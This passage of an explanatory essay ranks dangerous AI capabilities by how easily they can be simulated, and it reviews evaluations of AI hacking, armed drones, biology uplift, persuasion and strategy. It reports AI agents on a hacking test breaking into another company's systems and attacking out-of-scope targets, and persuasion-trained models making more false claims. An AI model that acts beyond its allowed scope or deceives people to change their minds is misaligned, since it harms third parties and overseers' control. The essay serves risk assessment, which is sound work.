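| Mass persuasion | Poorly | About ten minutes with a real person | Stated opinions yes, votes rarely |
| Political and military strategy | Hardly at all | Months to decades | Rarely, because outcomes have many causes |

The order mainly follows the first column because the argument is about simulators. If all three columns counted equally, persuasion would move ahead of biology, since trying a message on someone takes minutes and a laboratory experiment can take weeks. AI research would rank almost as high as hacking, because a training run is a real experiment done on a computer.

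### Hacking

Most hacking targets run software that anyone can install, so a program can practise on a copy with the same flaws as the original. A computer can also score the result exactly, for example by hiding a secret string on the target machine and checking whether the attacker retrieves it.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn software flaws into the building blocks of attack code and combine these into a complete attack. Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched and it would not publish the details.

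Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

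The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded across 21 major organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so extra spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

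The argument predicts this contrast, since an exploit either works or doesn't, whereas someone has to judge whether a suspected flaw matters. The contrast may also reflect what researchers can measure. Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so a large gain in that skill could have gone unnoticed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such network, The Last Ones, which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. The table gives the number of complete takeovers of this network and two others.

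| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
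| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from a November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved the longest tasks so often that the test could no longer measure them properly, because only six tasks took experts eight hours or more.

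AISI built Zero Energy to be harder than the earlier networks, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes the designers had not intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

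These tests probably overstate how well the models would do against a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. With no one watching, a model gets no feedback on whether its attack would have set off an alarm. The tests copy the software accurately but leave out the defenders, much as driving simulators lack realistic pedestrians.

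Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware products. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. During a benchmark of 20 known flaws in a browser component, it found two unreported ones and used them in an attack.

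By December 2026, AI could quickly and cheaply carry out long attacks that would take skilled people days. None of these tests compared a model with the best human hackers on the same target, so they don't show that AI is superhuman at hacking.

### Armed drones

Drones trained mostly in simulation can race about as well as the best human pilots. An armed drone also has to find its target, tell it apart from decoys and civilians, and keep working when the enemy jams its radio link and satellite navigation.

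AI won its first well-known air battle inside a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program, trained by reinforcement learning, received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from its sensors. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

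Three years later, AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a human-flown F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA did not say which side won. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, which suggests how much work remained after success in simulation.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the operator's skill. One of the main reasons was jamming of the radio link between drone and operator. Some drones now carry software that locks on to a target and flies the last stretch without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025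 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate is based on wartime experience rather than a controlled test.

This software only needs to keep a drone flying when the pilot loses the signal, which is much easier than beating a good pilot in a race. It is easy to simulate random losses of the radio link, but harder to simulate an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks.

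AI became good at flying drones around a known course before it became good at hacking, even though software is easier to simulate than air and motors. The Swift drone beat champion racers in 2023, while AISI says that in early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Drone combat as a whole came after hacking.

### Chemistry and biology

AI has been most successful at designing molecules when a laboratory can quickly check the result, such as whether a protein binds to its target. Many weapons-related questions lack such a check, and researchers can't ethically test them on people. In 2022 a drug company reported that its software took under six hours to list 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic. Nobody made or tested them, so the result shows how quickly a program can generate candidates but gives little evidence of how accurate its predictions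 were.

Most public research instead examines whether AI could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. Models have outscored experts on written tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a score of 31% is better than the median expert's on questions chosen to match each expert's field. All the models it evaluated scored between 48.3% and 61%.

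People with little knowledge of biology can also use the models to do better on such tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult problems on a computer, with or without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The study had only 57 participants.

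The gain largely disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted basic laboratory tasks without human guidance. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

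The trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase in success, but it could have missed a moderate one because so few people succeeded in either group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further through the steps of most tasks even when they did not finish.

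The difference between the written and physical results fits the simulator argument, because exam questions have answer keys while laboratory work gives slow, confusing feedback. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that the models had often given wrong advice. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Lack of practical skill was therefore only part of the obstacle, and a new trial might find a larger effect.

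Forecasters had expected more from AI in the 2025 trial. In a comment published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. He also warns that a trial may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn how to use it.

So far, biology has lagged behind hacking, in line with the argument's ordering, if the test is whether AI can bring about a complete result in the physical world. But AI surpassed experts at giving advice in biology before any model had completed one of AISI's network attacks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

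### Persuasion

Persuasion is the hardest capability for the ranking to explain. No program can accurately predict how a particular person will respond to an argument, but a developer can test arguments on real people instead, since millions already talk to chatbots and a survey company can find thousands more within days.

The largest experiment so far involved 76,977 people in Britain. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran it with AISI and published it in *Science* in December 2025. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Talking to a model changed opinions about 40 to 50% more than reading a short message written by the same model.

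The team then looked for what made the models more persuasive. Training them further for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and telling them how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence, or with statements that looked like them, worked best. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at first. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

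One of the training methods resembles a learned simulator. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. During a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This made the open models about two percentage points more persuasive on average. It also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

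The persuasion-trained models also made more false claims because the training rewarded changes of opinion, much as improving wire length in chip placement made timing worse.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections, in a study that *Nature* published at the same time. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of typical political advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

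AI has persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders have. An earlier study led by Hackenburg found that GPT-4 wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of human experts. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz while either a model or a person tried to steer their answers in live conversation. The model succeeded more often, even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus. But those persuaders were ordinary participants, so we can't tell from this study whether AI would beat a skilled campaigner or salesperson.

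#### Practising on real people

A developer learns very little from a single conversation about which argument works better, because people's opinions vary for many other reasons. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's initial views. Detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a chatbot 90% of the time would take about 8,400 people per version, while a five-point difference would take about 340.

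These numbers are large for a university but small for a company with a popular chatbot. At $3 per participant, an experiment the size of the British one would cost about $230,000, roughly an eighth of the cost of the 153-person laboratory trial. A developer could also measure opinions without paying anyone, by watching how users' views change as they talk.

Language models might reduce the need to test on people by standing in for them. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. Choosing between two similar arguments is probably harder, as choosing between similar layouts was for the proxy in chip placement.

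The weak point is the measure of success, because the opinion polls that a persuasive AI might optimise are a proxy for votes, and possibly a poor one. People in these experiments agreed to talk about politics for several minutes and said what they thought immediately afterwards. A campaign needs people to pay attention without being paid, to keep their new opinion and to vote. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero.

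The ranking puts persuasion fourth, but by 2025 AI had matched or beaten ordinary people at changing opinions, no later than it reached expert level at hacking. Defenders of the ranking could reasonably reply that changing a stated opinion is only a small part of mass persuasion, as flying a course is only a small part of air combat. But then the ranking can't be used to predict much about the smaller skill, which may be enough to do harm.

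### Political and military strategy

Strategy should come last, because even a simple choice can require 80 or so trials of each option, and nobody can replay a war or an election to collect them. The Correlates of War project's standard list of conflicts includes only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, fought under very different conditions.

Board games don't fill this gap, although programs can now beat the best people at Stratego and do well at Diplomacy. Real leaders can misunderstand the situation, break the rules or stop caring about what they wanted at the start. A war game adds some of this uncertainty, but a panel of experts usually decides who did well.

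War games with language models have mostly measured how the models behave rather than how well they plan. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on some choices, including how aggressive to be. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. Neither experiment can show whether the models' decisions were good, because there is no real crisis to compare them with.

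AI has helped more with the parts of military planning that people can check quickly. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses software called Maven to find possible targets in images and other data. According to a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting unit that needed about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff can check a suggested target against the image more easily than they can tell whether attacking it will help win the war.

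The record therefore supports the two ends of the ranking better than the middle. AI hacking has advanced very quickly, and there is no good evidence of superhuman strategy. In drones, biology and persuasion, AI acquired a narrow skill early but has not mastered a broader one.

### Help that isn't superhuman

The simulator argument is about when AI will beat the best people, but an attacker may need much less than that. Expert-level help is dangerous if it is cheap and available to people who could not get it before.

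For example, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, someone with $100,000 could try to break into about 600 networks. If defenders stopped 99% of the attempts, about six would still succeed. No attempt would need to be better than a skilled human hacker's, and the attacker could choose whichever networks turned out to be badly protected. (OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from doing this.)

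Such safeguards work only on models that stay under a company's control. AISI found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps so quickly. If they do, holding back a dangerous model gives defenders several months to fix their systems.

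Biology raises the same problem with much higher stakes. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Starting from 6.6%, a fivefold increase would mean that a third of novices succeeded, far below what an expert could do.

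### Attackers who practise on the real target

A poor simulator also matters less to someone who can practise on real targets. Without asking permission, a hacker can probe a company's public website, and a propagandist can post thousands of messages and keep the ones that spread.

In early 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where members award points to arguments that change their minds. In the draft results, the AI comments earned these points several times as often as the average member's comments. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators complained. A less scrupulous group could run the same experiment for longer and use the points to train its model.

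War also provides real trials, with terrible loss of life. By late 2024, the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected about two million hours of video from drones at the front, which developers can use to train software to recognise targets. The video reflects the jamming, weather and camouflage that simulators leave out.

AI systems may attack a real target when they are supposed to be practising. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a simulated version with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better.

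When hackers practice on real systems, a failed break-in can alert the defenders, and an exploit may stop working once they have seen it. Real-world practice is even harder in biology, where each experiment is slow and the materials could kill the person handling them. Practice in the real world therefore moves persuasion up the order, helps hackers against weak or careless targets, and changes little in biology.

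### What to test for first

People who trust the ranking would put most of their testing effort into hacking. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so annual or even six-monthly tests would be out of date much of the time. One test per model is not enough either, because AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a network that no model had completed before. Hacking tests are easy to repeat, since a computer can reset the network and score the next attempt.

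People who accept the argument would put less effort into strategy, where a test might not tell them much. For drones, they would watch for simulators that include realistic jamming and opponents, since they would expect rapid progress after that.

Critics of the ranking would first consider how much damage each capability could do. A biological attack could kill far more people than most break-ins, so a small chance of one may deserve more attention than a likely hack. Biology also needs early testing because its tests are slow. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. A government that started a biology trial only after hacking tests showed dangerous capabilities would then wait at least a year for the results.

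The record is also biased toward skills that are easy to test, and the copied environment and quick score that make a skill easy to practise make it easy to test too. AISI can give a model a dozen attempts at a network in a few weeks, but nobody can do the same with a biological weapon or an election. Hacking would therefore appear to come first even if another capability had arrived at the same time. Persuasion looked harmless for years partly because few people had run experiments large enough to measure it.

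This objection seems right about what to test, but less damaging to the argument about how often to test. Where a simulator is good, testers should expect sudden progress and repeat their tests with every new version of a model. Where the only trustworthy trial involves real people or a real laboratory, they need to start testing long before they expect a problem. METR's author suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests, which companies can still run on each model between trials.

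He also proposes that companies build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because good ones take months to develop. This matters most for capabilities low in the ranking, where a warning is likely to come late. For persuasion, a first step would be to repeat the large opinion experiments with every major model, measuring how many false claims each makes as well as how many minds it changes.
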